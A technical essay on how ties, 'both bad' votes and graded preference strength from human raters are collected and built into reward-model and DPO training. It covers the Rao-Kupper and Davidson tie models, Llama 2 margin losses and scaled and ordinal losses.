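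In the larger HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, the distribution of votes differed by which company supplied the raters. Scale AI's raters handled general, scientific and coding tasks, and their votes clustered around "better" for one response or the other. Raters from a company called Translated handled tasks in languages other than English. Their votes clustered around zero, and "slightly better" was more common.

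Wang and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Scale AI may have trained its raters, openly or otherwise, to give stronger judgments. The non-English prompts may also have been easier, so the models' responses differed less. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT before April 2023, when users may have kept their requests simple because models were weaker.

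Neither reason explains all of Nvidia's data. Scale AI's raters also judged the earlier HelpSteer2 pairs, and those results clustered around zero, which counts against the idea that the company's raters simply give strong judgments. ShareGPT prompts don't always produce hedged judgments either, since the coding prompts came from ShareGPT too and produced strong ones. Perhaps Scale AI changed its training between the two projects, or perhaps code makes large differences easier to see, because one program works and the other doesn't. Nvidia could have separated the explanations by giving the same few hundred pairs to both companies.

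Nvidia does not seem to have published how often raters chose "Neither response is valid". In HelpSteer2, fewer than 10% of samples ended up with under three usable votes, but that figure combines "neither" votes with skipped tasks. It also misses some "neither" votes, because a sample with five raters could lose one or two votes and still have three. For HelpSteer3, Nvidia removed every sample with even one "neither" vote, so the rate can't be calculated from the remaining comparisons.

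### Adding or removing a button

All of these comparisons leave cause and effect uncertain. Arena visitors and Nvidia's raters had different buttons, but they also saw different responses and had different reasons for rating them. A better test would show the same responses to similar raters and decide at random who gets a tie option. There seems to be no large published experiment of this kind with AI responses, but researchers in other fields have run similar ones.

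Food companies often ask people to taste two samples and say which they prefer, sometimes with a "no preference" option. Researchers sometimes make the two samples identical, so that any preference must come from something other than the food. *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Marchisano et al., 2003) and other studies have found that a majority of people typically name a favourite between identical samples, even when they could answer "no preference".

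People seem to assume that someone who hands them two samples expects them to find a difference. Raters who are paid to compare AI responses could easily assume the same. If so, the tie rate understates how often they see no real difference, and offering a tie option only partly prevents them from reporting differences they don't see. A developer could measure this cheaply by occasionally showing raters two copies of the same response, perhaps with trivial changes in wording so that they don't notice the repetition.

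Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked random halves of a survey sample the same questions, one half with an explicit middle option and the other without. In their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, they reported that offering the middle option often raised the share of people choosing it by 10 to 20 percentage points. Among people who still chose a side, the split between the two sides usually changed little. People with weak feelings were the most likely to move to the middle.

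If raters behave similarly, leaving out the tie option mainly splits the undecided raters between the two responses, which adds noise but doesn't change which response wins.

In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson compared shoppers' decisions with and without the option of choosing nothing. When people could decline to choose, products that were average in every respect lost a larger share than products with clear strengths and weaknesses. People who are unsure tend to pick the safe, middling product when they have to choose, but many of them would rather pick nothing.

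This suggests that forced choice could favour bland AI responses. Suppose one answer to a question about a family quarrel is cautious and forgettable, while another has excellent advice and one tactless sentence. Unsure raters may lean towards the first answer if they must choose, but could decline to choose if allowed. The winner might then depend on which options raters are given, even if their opinions of both answers stay the same. However, choosing a response for a stranger is different from buying a camera, so the size of the effect may differ.

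Some evidence from surveys also supports Nvidia's worry that an easy option encourages lazy answers. Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002) studied surveys that offered some people a "no opinion" answer. People who put little effort into the survey were more likely to choose it, and it was used more for questions near the end. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent, which suggests that many who chose it could have given a meaningful opinion. "No opinion" is closer to "can't tell" than to "tie", but a tired rater could also choose "tie" to finish early.

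### AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to compare responses, but there is little direct evidence on whether these judges declare ties or reject both responses as often as people do. Most published figures are for ties that a procedure created, rather than cases where the judge answered "tie".

*TODO* found that 17.0% of pairs had identical scores in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses. This is close to Chatbot Arena's 18.7% tie rate, but probably only by coincidence. GPT-4 scored on a limited scale, and a finer scale would have produced fewer ties from the same opinions.

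Ties can also come from a common check for position bias. AI judges often favour a response because of its position on the page, so researchers ask the judge twice, swapping the order, and record a tie if it picks whichever response is shown first both times. Wang and colleagues cite position biases of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges, whereas their human raters chose the second response only about 5 percentage points more often than the first. An AI judge with a strong position bias would therefore produce many ties even if it never rated two responses as equal.

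Forcing an AI judge to pick a winner can also make it disagree with human raters. The human raters in *PRIMEAPE* saw no difference in safety in at least 85.5% of pairs in every language. A judge that always named a safer response would disagree with them on all of those pairs.

There seem to be no comparable figures for "both bad". The automated judge in the Aya evaluation had a single option for both kinds of tie, so its results don't give a separate rate for rejecting both responses. To compare AI judges with people properly, researchers would have to offer them the same four options on the same pairs. Arena's public data would be a good starting point.

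### From a rejection rate to the responses

Chen and colleagues describe a rejection with a simple rule. If *q*_A and *q*_B are the quality of the two responses as the rater sees it, and *t* is her acceptability threshold, she rejects both when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < t$$

The rate can rise because the responses get worse, because the rater notices more of their flaws, or because she raises *t*, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

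A developer can rule out some explanations for a rising rejection rate by continuing to include a set of old models in the comparisons. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models. The rejection rate on these models' pairs rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, which would have looked like a steady decline in quality. When the researchers subtracted, for each model, the monthly changes on pairs that did not include that model, the average rise shrank to 0.19 points. So if rejections of a new assistant and of the old models both rise by three points in a month, the cause is probably a change in the raters or their questions, not a decline in the assistant.

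Even if raters were perfectly consistent, the rate would not show how many responses were unacceptable. If Arena visitors followed the rule above and clicked "tie" only when both responses were acceptable, then both responses were unacceptable in 17.0% of votes. Another 64.3% of votes had a winner, but those votes don't show whether the losing response was acceptable. The share of all responses that were unacceptable could therefore be anywhere from 17.0%, if all the losing responses were acceptable, to about 49% (17.0 + 64.3/2), if none were.

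## How a tie enters training

The plain ranking loss requires a winner and a loser, so a developer must decide how to handle ties before training. Suppose 100 raters compare the two responses about the care home. Response A, which stresses the son's exhaustion, gets 45 votes, response B gets 15, and 40 raters click "tie". The score gap that a reward model learns from these votes could be 0.62, 0.77 or 1.10, depending on how the developer treats the 40 ties.

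### Deleting the ties

Many developers delete ties. If 45 of 100 raters pick A, 15 pick B and 40 call a tie, deleting the ties leaves 60 votes, of which A has 75%. The Bradley-Terry model converts 75% into a gap of 1.10 between the two responses' scores. It would give the same gap if 75 raters had picked A, 25 had picked B and none had called a tie.

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) give two examples of developers avoiding close pairs. For Llama 3, Meta kept pairs in which one response was "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar responses. Qwen2's developers had a reward model score several responses to each request and trained only on the best and the worst.

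*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) argues that nearly tied pairs weaken the training signal and can pull the model in conflicting directions. If one rater slightly prefers A and another slightly prefers B, the two votes largely cancel out.

The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper objected to deleting ties in 1967. They wrote that a statistical model without ties is "not making full use of the information contained in the no-preference class". In the care-home example, 40 raters saw no winner, which suggests that the responses are closer than a 75% win rate implies. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a similar effect in comparisons of whole models. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side reduced the estimated differences between the closest models, so deleting ties made those models look easier to tell apart.

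Including ties in training sometimes makes little difference. *RENEW* (2026) compares training with and without ties for programs that learn to predict what happens next in simple puzzle games. A simulated judge preferred whichever prediction was closer to the truth and declared a tie if both had the same error. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties lowered a baseline method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. The uncertainty ranges overlapped in both cases.

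### Half a win each

Christiano and colleagues deleted the "can't tell" answers but kept the ties. They recorded each tie as half a vote for each clip. If *g* is the score gap, the loss for a tie is then

$$\text{loss} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-g)$$

This loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero. At a gap of 2 it is 1.13, and its gradient of 0.38 lowers the higher score and raises the lower one by the same amount. Adding ties to votes that have a winner therefore makes the gap smaller. In the care-home example, A now has 65 votes out of 100, and the gap falls to 0.62.

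Christiano and colleagues found ties useful as long as they weren't too common. In some of their experiments, a simulated judge compared clips of Atari games by the points earned. In games where points are rare, both clips often earned none. The judge had access to both zero scores, but the half-and-half label recorded only that the scores were equal.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) still describes half-wins as a common heuristic for ranking whole models.

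In *EditReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for edited images, if two images tie overall but each is better in one respect, the researchers put the pair into the training data twice, once with each image as the winner. They report smoother training and more consistent improvement. However, if a reward model gives each image only one overall score, the losses on the two copies add up to exactly twice the half-win loss. Any advantage over half-wins would have to come from training on the separate qualities, or from giving these ties more weight.

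### A separate probability for ties

Instead of forcing ties into a model that has no place for them, a developer can use one that predicts three outcomes. Rao and Kupper assumed that people can't perceive very small differences. If the difference a rater perceives is below some threshold *t*, she declares a tie. Their formulas are

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(g - t), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(g + t) - \sigma(g - t)$$

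and B wins with probability σ(−*g* − *t*). If *t* is 0, ties disappear and the Bradley-Terry model remains. If *t* is 0.5, two responses with equal scores tie 24.5% of the time, and two responses with a gap of 2 tie 10.7% of the time.

Roger Davidson proposed a different model in 1970. It gives each response a merit *m*, which is *e* raised to its score, and makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two merits, the square root of their product:

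$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{m_A m_B}}{m_A + m_B + \nu\sqrt{m_A m_B}}$$

Here *ν* sets how common ties are. Each outcome has a weight, and its probability is its share of the total weight. If A's merit is 4, B's is 1 and *ν* is 1, the weights are 4 for A, 1 for B and 2 for a tie, so the chance of a tie is two in seven.

The table compares the two models after setting *ν* to 0.65, so that both predict the same share of ties between equal responses.

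| Score gap | Tie probability, Rao-Kupper | Tie probability, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 19.5% | 22.3% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 17.4% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 7.9% |

Davidson's model predicts more ties between unequal responses than Rao and Kupper's. The two models also give different odds for votes that have a winner. In Davidson's model, if we remove the tie's tickets from the raffle, A still has four tickets to B's one, so the odds between them are the same as without ties. In Rao and Kupper's model, ties replace the narrowest wins. The weaker response loses a larger share of its wins because they are usually narrow. With a gap of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, the better response wins 10.8 times as often as the weaker one, compared with 7.4 times under Davidson's model.

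Whether deleting ties distorts the gap depends on how raters behave. If they behave as Davidson assumed, the 45 to 15 split still gives the correct gap of 1.10 after the 40 ties are deleted. If they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, the gap that fits all 100 votes is 0.77, and deleting the ties exaggerates it. Counting ties as half-wins makes the gap too small under either model.

Schuman and Presser's survey experiments offer a little evidence for Davidson's model, because adding a middle option usually left the split between the two sides almost unchanged. But the models are hard to tell apart when opinion is fairly even. For example, under Rao and Kupper's model with a threshold of 0.5, letting undecided people declare a tie would raise a 60% majority only to about 62% among those who still chose a side.

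In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) worked out how much forced choice shrinks the learned reward gap between two responses if raters follow Rao and Kupper's model. They assumed that raters who see no real difference pick at random when they have to choose, which on average has the same effect as giving each response half a win. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these choices may still rank the right response ahead, but it learns too small a gap, even with unlimited data. With the threshold of 1.61 from their main experiments, a true gap of 2 becomes about 1.30. The shortfall grows with the true gap but never exceeds 0.96.

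In training, both models also pull the scores of tied responses together. With the settings in the table and a gap of 2, the gradient for a tie is 0.74 under Rao and Kupper's model and 0.31 under Davidson's. The gradients on the two scores are equal and opposite, as they are for a forced choice, so a tie can't lower both scores directly.

### The experiments of 2024

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested both models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A response's score depends on how much more likely the assistant is to write it than the starting model was.

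The researchers chose the ties in their experiments from automatic scores, and no rater declared any of them. For translation, a language model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure, scored them. The researchers treated the best and worst versions as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, every pair in the data already had a winner. The researchers trained a model on those choices and treated the pair it scored most closely for each post as a tie. This gave them about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data.

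Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response labelled as the winner, made results worse on all three tasks (Chinese translation, French translation and summarisation). That supports the common practice of deleting close pairs. Treating the same pairs as ties, under either Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's model, gave results about as good as using clear pairs alone and kept the trained model closer to the starting model. Both tie models were set so that equal responses would tie half the time.

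The trained models were also tested on whether they could recognise ties in new Chinese translations, using Rao and Kupper's rule to classify each pair. With the weakest penalty for drifting from the starting model, a model trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone correctly identified 87.1% of clear pairs but only 33.1% of ties. The version trained on ties with Rao and Kupper's rule identified 74.5% of clear pairs and 71.7% of ties.

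The score gaps suggest why. When ordinary DPO was trained only on clear pairs, the gaps for tied pairs averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so many pairs had a very large gap in one direction or the other. Training with Rao and Kupper's model reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. With ties deleted, nothing in the training data showed that similar translations should have similar scores.

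These results may not fully apply to ties that people declare. Two translations with almost the same BLEURT score are close on that measure, but the five raters in the care-home example clicked "tie" for five different reasons.

Liu and colleagues used two AI models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to label ties. They asked each model, yes or no, whether the two responses in each of Anthropic's comparisons were "equally good". Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties (roughly 0.5%) and Qwen labelled 3,553 (roughly 2%). Both shares are far below the tie rate on Chatbot Arena, although its visitors compared different responses.

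Because ties were rare, the researchers built smaller training sets with a higher share of them and compared ordinary DPO with a version that used Rao and Kupper's model. Whichever AI model had not labelled the ties judged the resulting responses. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and did best when the training set contained only ties.

That last result is a good reason not to train on ties as if they were clear preferences, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything from the ties themselves. In DPO, every score gap starts at zero, so a loss that only pulls gaps towards zero has nothing to change. The version trained only on ties should therefore have stayed almost identical to the starting model. It probably won because ordinary DPO made the model worse by training it on nearly arbitrary winners.

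Liu and colleagues also tried correcting the shrunken gaps in data without any ties. The correction raised a very small model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices from 53.3% to 60.4%. The corrected version of a larger model won 56% of decided comparisons with Llama as the judge and 54% with Qwen. The correction requires guessing how often raters would have declared a tie if they had been given the option.

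### Do reward models score equally good answers alike?

More recent work on video includes ties that people declared. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model gave many tied pairs a sizeable score gap. A reward model trained with Rao and Kupper's formulas gave most tied pairs a gap near zero and kept large gaps for clear wins.

*Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same formulas, with a setting that makes two equally good videos tie two times out of three. Labelling any two bad videos as a tie can lower accuracy because one may be much worse than the other, and *SoliReward* (2025) reports such a drop.

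*RewardBench 2* includes 102 prompts with several equally valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Suppose a reward model gives "red" a score of 5, "green" a score of 2 and "grey" a score of 1. The correct answers, red and green, both score higher than the wrong one, grey, but the model fails the second condition because red and green are 3 apart while green is 1 above grey. If an assistant were trained on these scores with a penalty weight of 1, from a starting model that gives both correct answers equally often, it would say "red" about 20 times as often as "green".

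The leading models listed in 2025 scored between 67.2 and 90.6 out of 100 on these prompts. The model with the best overall result scored 81.2 on them, so a reward model can be good at finding the best answer and still rank equally good ones arbitrarily. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left out these prompts because they didn't fit its evaluation method.

The benchmark also relies on its creators to label the wrong answers. A reward model that gives red and green the same score might give grey and beige the same score too, so equal scores alone don't show that it rates either pair as correct.

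### Seeing no difference and being unable to compare

A tie combines two questions: whether the rater sees a difference, and which response that difference favours. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) separates them. Its judge is a language model that compares two texts and describes how they differ. In one test, the model compared job application letters in which the researchers had planted differences, such as years of experience.

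For each feature, the statistical model first predicts whether the judge will mention it, which is more likely the more the letters differ on that feature. If the judge does mention it, the model predicts which letter the judge will call stronger. If the judge doesn't, this counts as evidence that the letters are similar on that feature. Each feature has its own baseline chance of being mentioned, because the judge may mention some features more readily than others.

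Applied to ratings of AI responses, this approach could show that two responses are equally honest but differ in kindness, which a single tie button wouldn't record. It wouldn't show whether the responses are both honest or both dishonest because, as Arnaudo and colleagues note, adding the same number to every letter's score for a feature leaves all the predictions unchanged.

It also wouldn't help David, who sees the differences between the care-home responses but can't rank them. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats ties and abstentions as the same outcome, which would record him as finding the responses equal. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, instead let people abstain when they can't compare two options. The chances of choosing A and choosing B must add up to 1 in the Bradley-Terry model, but in theirs the total can be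 lower, and the remainder is the chance of abstaining.

Their example is a poll about who should give the main talk at a conference. Two candidates may have such different profiles that some voters abstain. If most voters still prefer one of them, the theory assumes that a chain of other candidates connects the two, each similar enough to the next that everyone can choose between them.

Another of their rules is harder to accept. If people prefer two options to a third, and never abstain when comparing them with it, then under this rule they won't abstain between the two either. Suppose everyone, including David, immediately ranks a blank page below both care-home responses. David should then be able to choose between the responses, but he can't. Knowing that both are better than nothing doesn't help him weigh a duty to his father against a duty to himself. The theory allows some abstentions,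 but it rules out David's once a blank page is among the options.

*DPO Unchained* is mainly theoretical and doesn't offer a tested way to train on such abstentions. For now, deleting David's vote is probably more faithful to his view than counting it as half a win for each response. His judgment would fail the small-improvement test for equality, and counting half a win each would pull the two responses' scores together even though he never said the responses were equal.

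### Two good letters and two bad plans

Suppose the reward model scores four responses to the same request from the man who has fallen out with his neighbour. It gives two civil letters a score of 5 each and two equally harmful plans a score of 1 each. With *t* at 0.5, Rao and Kupper's model predicts a tie 24.5% of the time for both pairs, because the two scores within each pair are equal.

This holds for any pair, because their formulas contain only the gap and the threshold. Adding a number *c* to both scores changes neither. Davidson's formula contains the merits themselves, so the result is less obvious. Adding *c* to both scores multiplies each merit by *e*ᶜ, and the geometric mean grows by the same factor:

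$$\sqrt{(e^{c}m_A)(e^{c}m_B)} = e^{c}\sqrt{m_A m_B}$$

Every term in the formula is now *e*ᶜ times as large, so the factor cancels and the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie stay the same. Both models are therefore shift invariant. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) places them in a broad family of models in which only the difference between two scores affects the result. Under either model, ties can't show whether the responses are good or bad, however many ties there are.

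Real tie rates may depend on how good the two responses are, as well as on the gap between them. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) argues that a single tie setting can't describe every pair of models, and gives each model its own tendency to tie. That tendency is separate from the model's score, so it doesn't measure how good the model is. But if better responses tied more often, a high tie rate would be evidence that both responses were good.

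Chess works like this. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, analysed 19,453 games between fairly evenly matched players at international tournaments and found that draws were more common between stronger players, probably because they make fewer mistakes. He then extended Davidson's model so that the chance of a draw depends on the players' average strength. Ignoring the advantage of playing white, the weight of a draw in his formula is

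$$\exp\left(\beta_0 + (1+\beta_1)\,\frac{r_A + r_B}{2}\right)$$

If *β*₁ is zero, this is Davidson's model. In 24,888 games from the US Chess Open, Glickman estimated *β*₁ at 0.12, and including it improved the fit considerably. The fitted formula gives a 24% chance of a draw between two equal players with a strength of 0, and 28% between two with a strength of 2. (The paper prints 49% for the stronger pair, but this doesn't follow from its formula.)

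This still doesn't provide a zero point. If we add *c* to every player's strength and subtract *β*₁*c* from *β*₀, every prediction stays the same. Glickman describes the model as invariant to such shifts and sets the average strength to zero for convenience. We can infer from the draws that one pair of players is stronger than another, but not that either pair is good by an outside standard.

Applied to AI responses, the model could nevertheless use tie rates to link scores that forced choices leave on separate scales, such as those for the neighbour request and the soup recipe. This would require *β*₀ and *β*₁ to be the same for all requests. With the chess values of *β*₀ and *β*₁, equal soup recipes that tied 28% of the time would score about 2 points higher than equal responses about the neighbour that tied 24% of the time. The scores for all requests would still share one unknown shift.

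However, *β*₀ probably varies between requests. Tang and colleagues found that very easy questions produce more ties, so the soup recipes might tie more often for that reason alone. If each request has its own *β*₀, the scales are no longer linked.

More ties might not mean better responses. In Christiano's pendulum task, a tie could mean that both attempts failed. If raters chose a tie most often when both responses were excellent or both were hopeless, the tie rate would be lowest somewhere in between. A developer could locate that point from the votes, but not tell whether it separated acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. To find out, the developer would have to ask raters which responses they accept and compare their answers with the tie rates.

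## How preference strength enters training: the Llama 2 margin loss and its successors

A rater who calls the vague harassment plan "significantly better" than the detailed one gives more information than a rater who calls it "slightly better". The plain ranking loss treats the two votes alike because it uses only the two responses' scores and which response won. To use preference strength, a developer has to change the loss. The best-known change is the one Meta made for Llama 2 in 2023.

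### A margin inside the loss

Meta subtracted a margin, *m*, from the score gap:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

The margin depended on how strongly the rater preferred the chosen response. Meta tried two sets of values.

| Margins | "Significantly better" | "Better" | "Slightly better" | "Negligibly better / unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
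| Large | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a rater prefers the vague plan to the detailed one, and the reward model scores them 2 and 1. With a margin of 0, the loss is 0.31 and the gradient on each score is 0.27, as under the plain loss. With a margin of 1, they rise to 0.69 and 0.50, as under the plain loss if the two scores were equal. With a margin of 3, they rise to 2.13 and 0.88, as under the plain loss if the reward model had scored the detailed plan 2 points higher. A margin of 3 therefore pushes the scores apart more than three times as hard as a margin of 0, even though the reward model already agrees with the rater.

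With a margin, the gradient also takes longer to vanish. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out that under the plain loss, the gradient vanishes as the reward model becomes confident. At a gap of 4, it is only 0.02 under the plain loss but still 0.27 with a margin of 3, so training with the margin keeps separating two responses that the reward model already ranks correctly with near certainty.

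An "unsure" vote has a margin of 0, so training treats it as an ordinary win for the response the rater chose, not as a tie. If the two scores are equal, the vote produces a gradient of 0.50 in favour of that response, while a tie counted as half a win each would leave the scores unchanged. If the chosen response is already 2 ahead, the vote widens the gap slightly, while a tie would narrow it.

### What the margins achieved

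Meta trained three versions of its helpfulness reward model, with no margin, small margins and large margins. It then checked how often each version gave the higher score to the response raters preferred.

| Accuracy on pairs rated | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Significantly better" | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| "Better" | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| "Slightly better" | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
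| "Negligibly better / unsure" | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margins helped most where the preference was strongest, but they raised the average by only about half a point. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of its 14 weekly batches, so the test set had at most 14,000, and each average has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The differences between the three versions are somewhat more reliable than the individual averages, because all three were tested on the same pairs. Still, this is weak evidence for a method that many later papers use as a baseline.

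The reward model in the column without margins was trained without strength labels, yet it agreed with raters on 79.1% of strong preferences and did little better than chance on the weakest. The strength labels evidently carry information, but a reward model can get much of it from the responses themselves.

Large margins had the side effect of pushing scores towards the extremes, until they began to split into a high cluster and a low one. This changes how an assistant trained on the scores behaves. In the earlier example, a gap of 1 led the trained assistant to write the better response 73% of the time, and a gap of 4 would raise that to 98%. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts and recommended more work on calibrating the scores.

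Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, brought the margin into DPO. They call the margin an offset and compute it as

$$\Delta = \alpha \, f(\text{score}_{\text{chosen}} - \text{score}_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here *f* is any function that increases with the difference in quality, and *α* sets how much the difference counts. When *α* = 0, the method is ordinary DPO.

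They tested it on a small language model trained to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the quality scores. They trained many versions and picked out those that no other version beat on both positivity and closeness to the starting model. Training with an offset produced all of these versions when they used 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% of them when they used 7,500. In a similar experiment on avoiding toxic text, the shares were 100%, 100% and 57%.

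In both experiments, the classifier that supplied the strengths was also the final judge, so the strengths were accurate by definition. The results show that correct strengths can help, but not whether raters supply them. A third experiment used people's scores for summaries, and the offset version again won more often on average against human-written summaries.

### Llama 3: a filter in place of a margin

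Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. Raters still graded their preferences in four steps, though the weakest was now "marginally better", without the word "unsure". Meta trained only on the two strongest grades and gave them equal weight.

A filter of this kind still uses preference strength, because it gives "significantly better" and "better" votes a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. Lambert notes that developers have improved reward models by using strength but have not settled on a standard way to do it.

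One reason to filter is that weak preferences may not last. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of the raters judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side for 34 of 46 "much better" votes (73.9%) and 17 of 29 "slightly better" votes (58.6%). With so few comparisons, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance. Even for "much better" votes, raters switched to the other answer or to "about the same" about a quarter of the time. The researchers then tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs.

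Filtering for clear wins has a drawback, because it raises the share of rejected responses that are obviously bad. Zhao warns that if all of them are, a reward model may learn coarse patterns, such as when to refuse or how to format an answer, but not subtle truthfulness.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, measured the effect of filtering. They trained an assistant with DPO on pairs that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10, then removed pairs with small score differences and trained again. The full data gave 7.40 out of 10 on a chat benchmark. Removing the 6% of pairs with equal scores lowered this to 6.93, but removing 65% of the pairs gave 7.07. A light filter is unlikely to do more harm than a heavy one, so some of these differences are probably noise. On a second dataset, based on votes by Reddit users, filtering could improve the result. Kim and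 colleagues think filtering helps most when the preferences are noisy.

### Counting strong votes more than once

Nvidia's Wang and colleagues moved the strength outside the logarithm:

$$\text{loss} = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

With *m* at 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", this scaled loss has the same effect as counting each "better" vote twice and each "much better" vote three times. At a gap of 1, a "much better" vote has a gradient of 0.81 under the scaled loss, close to the 0.88 under the margin loss. At a gap of 4, the gradient is 0.05 under the scaled loss and 0.27 under the margin loss. The scaled loss therefore gives strong votes more weight without requiring any particular distance between the scores.

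Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses on the same 6,766 training pairs, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter model. They repeated the comparison starting from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table gives the results on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

| Loss | Trained from scratch | Started from the helpfulness model |
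|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss scored highest both times. When training began from scratch, the margin loss and the plain loss had equal averages, but the margin loss did better on safety pairs (94.6 against 90.5) and worse on reasoning pairs (94.8 against 97.9). Each figure seems to come from a single training run. Starting with the helpfulness model improved results about as much as changing the loss did.

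Other developers have chosen steeper weights. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model called INF-ORM, for which GPT-4o graded how much better the chosen response was. Pairs graded "much better" have a weight of 10, those graded "better" 3 and those graded "slightly better" 1. The paper calls these numbers margins, but its formula multiplies the loss by them, so this is a scaled loss. Neither method includes a way to determine whether a strong preference should count three times as much as a weak one or ten times as much.

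*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the margin according to the reward model's own confidence instead of asking people how strong their preferences are. This saves money, but the margin then contains no information about how strongly raters feel.

Without strength labels, the plain loss is hard to beat. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried eight losses, several designed to push the two scores further apart, on about 80,000 pairs. The plain loss had the best average on RewardBench, at 93.8, and the closest rivals scored 93.7 and 93.6. The rival losses applied the same rule to every pair, however strong the preference, so the result isn't evidence against margins based on strength. It does show that separating scores more widely isn't useful in itself, so any benefit of the Llama 2 loss would have to come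 from the raters' grades.

### Turning strength into a target

If every vote on a pair goes the same way, the plain, margin and scaled losses all keep falling however large the gap grows, so even a unanimous "slightly better" pushes the gap toward infinity. Kim and colleagues trace this to the plain loss's assumption that the chosen response should win with probability 1, which the logistic function reaches only at an infinite gap.

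They replace the 1 with a target that depends on strength. If *d* is the difference in quality between the two responses and *γ* is a scaling factor, the target is

$$p = \sigma(\gamma d)$$

and the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -p \log \sigma(g) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-g)$$

where *g* is the score gap. This is smallest when the gap is exactly *γd*. Suppose GPT-4 gives two responses 8 and 6, and *γ* is 0.5. The target is 0.73, and the gap settles at 1. If the gap reaches 3, the loss pulls the scores back together, which neither the margin loss nor the scaled loss would do. The half-win treatment of ties is the special case in which *p* is 0.5.

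Kim and colleagues trained reward models this way and compared them on RewardBench with models trained on the plain loss. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 65.7 against 63.6, and the 7-billion one scored 74.6 against 73.3. The larger model did better on safety but lost six points on reasoning. The method also seemed to help in best-of-N sampling. The answers selected by the new reward models kept improving as the number of candidates grew, while those selected by the plain models stopped improving after 64 candidates and, for the smaller model, got slightly worse at 256.

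Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use the same loss but interpret the target as the share of people who would prefer the response. A "slightly better" vote becomes 0.75, a tie 0.5 and a "better" vote 1. They propose telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. Individual raters may be wrong, but the method assumes that their answers average out to the true share.

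If that assumption holds, finer scales and forced choice give the same answer when data is unlimited, but finer scales give less noisy results when data is limited. To test this, the researchers treated a strong existing reward model as the truth and used it to generate votes on scales with different numbers of levels. A small Llama model trained on two-way votes scored 76.7% on RewardBench. Adding a tie option raised this to 80.2%, and five levels gave 81.0%. A small Gemma model rose from 82.4% to 85.8% with ties and stayed there with five levels.

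So most of the gain came from letting the simulated raters declare a tie, and the extra grades of preference added little. These raters also satisfied the averaging assumption by design. None of them was careless or understood "slightly" differently from the others.

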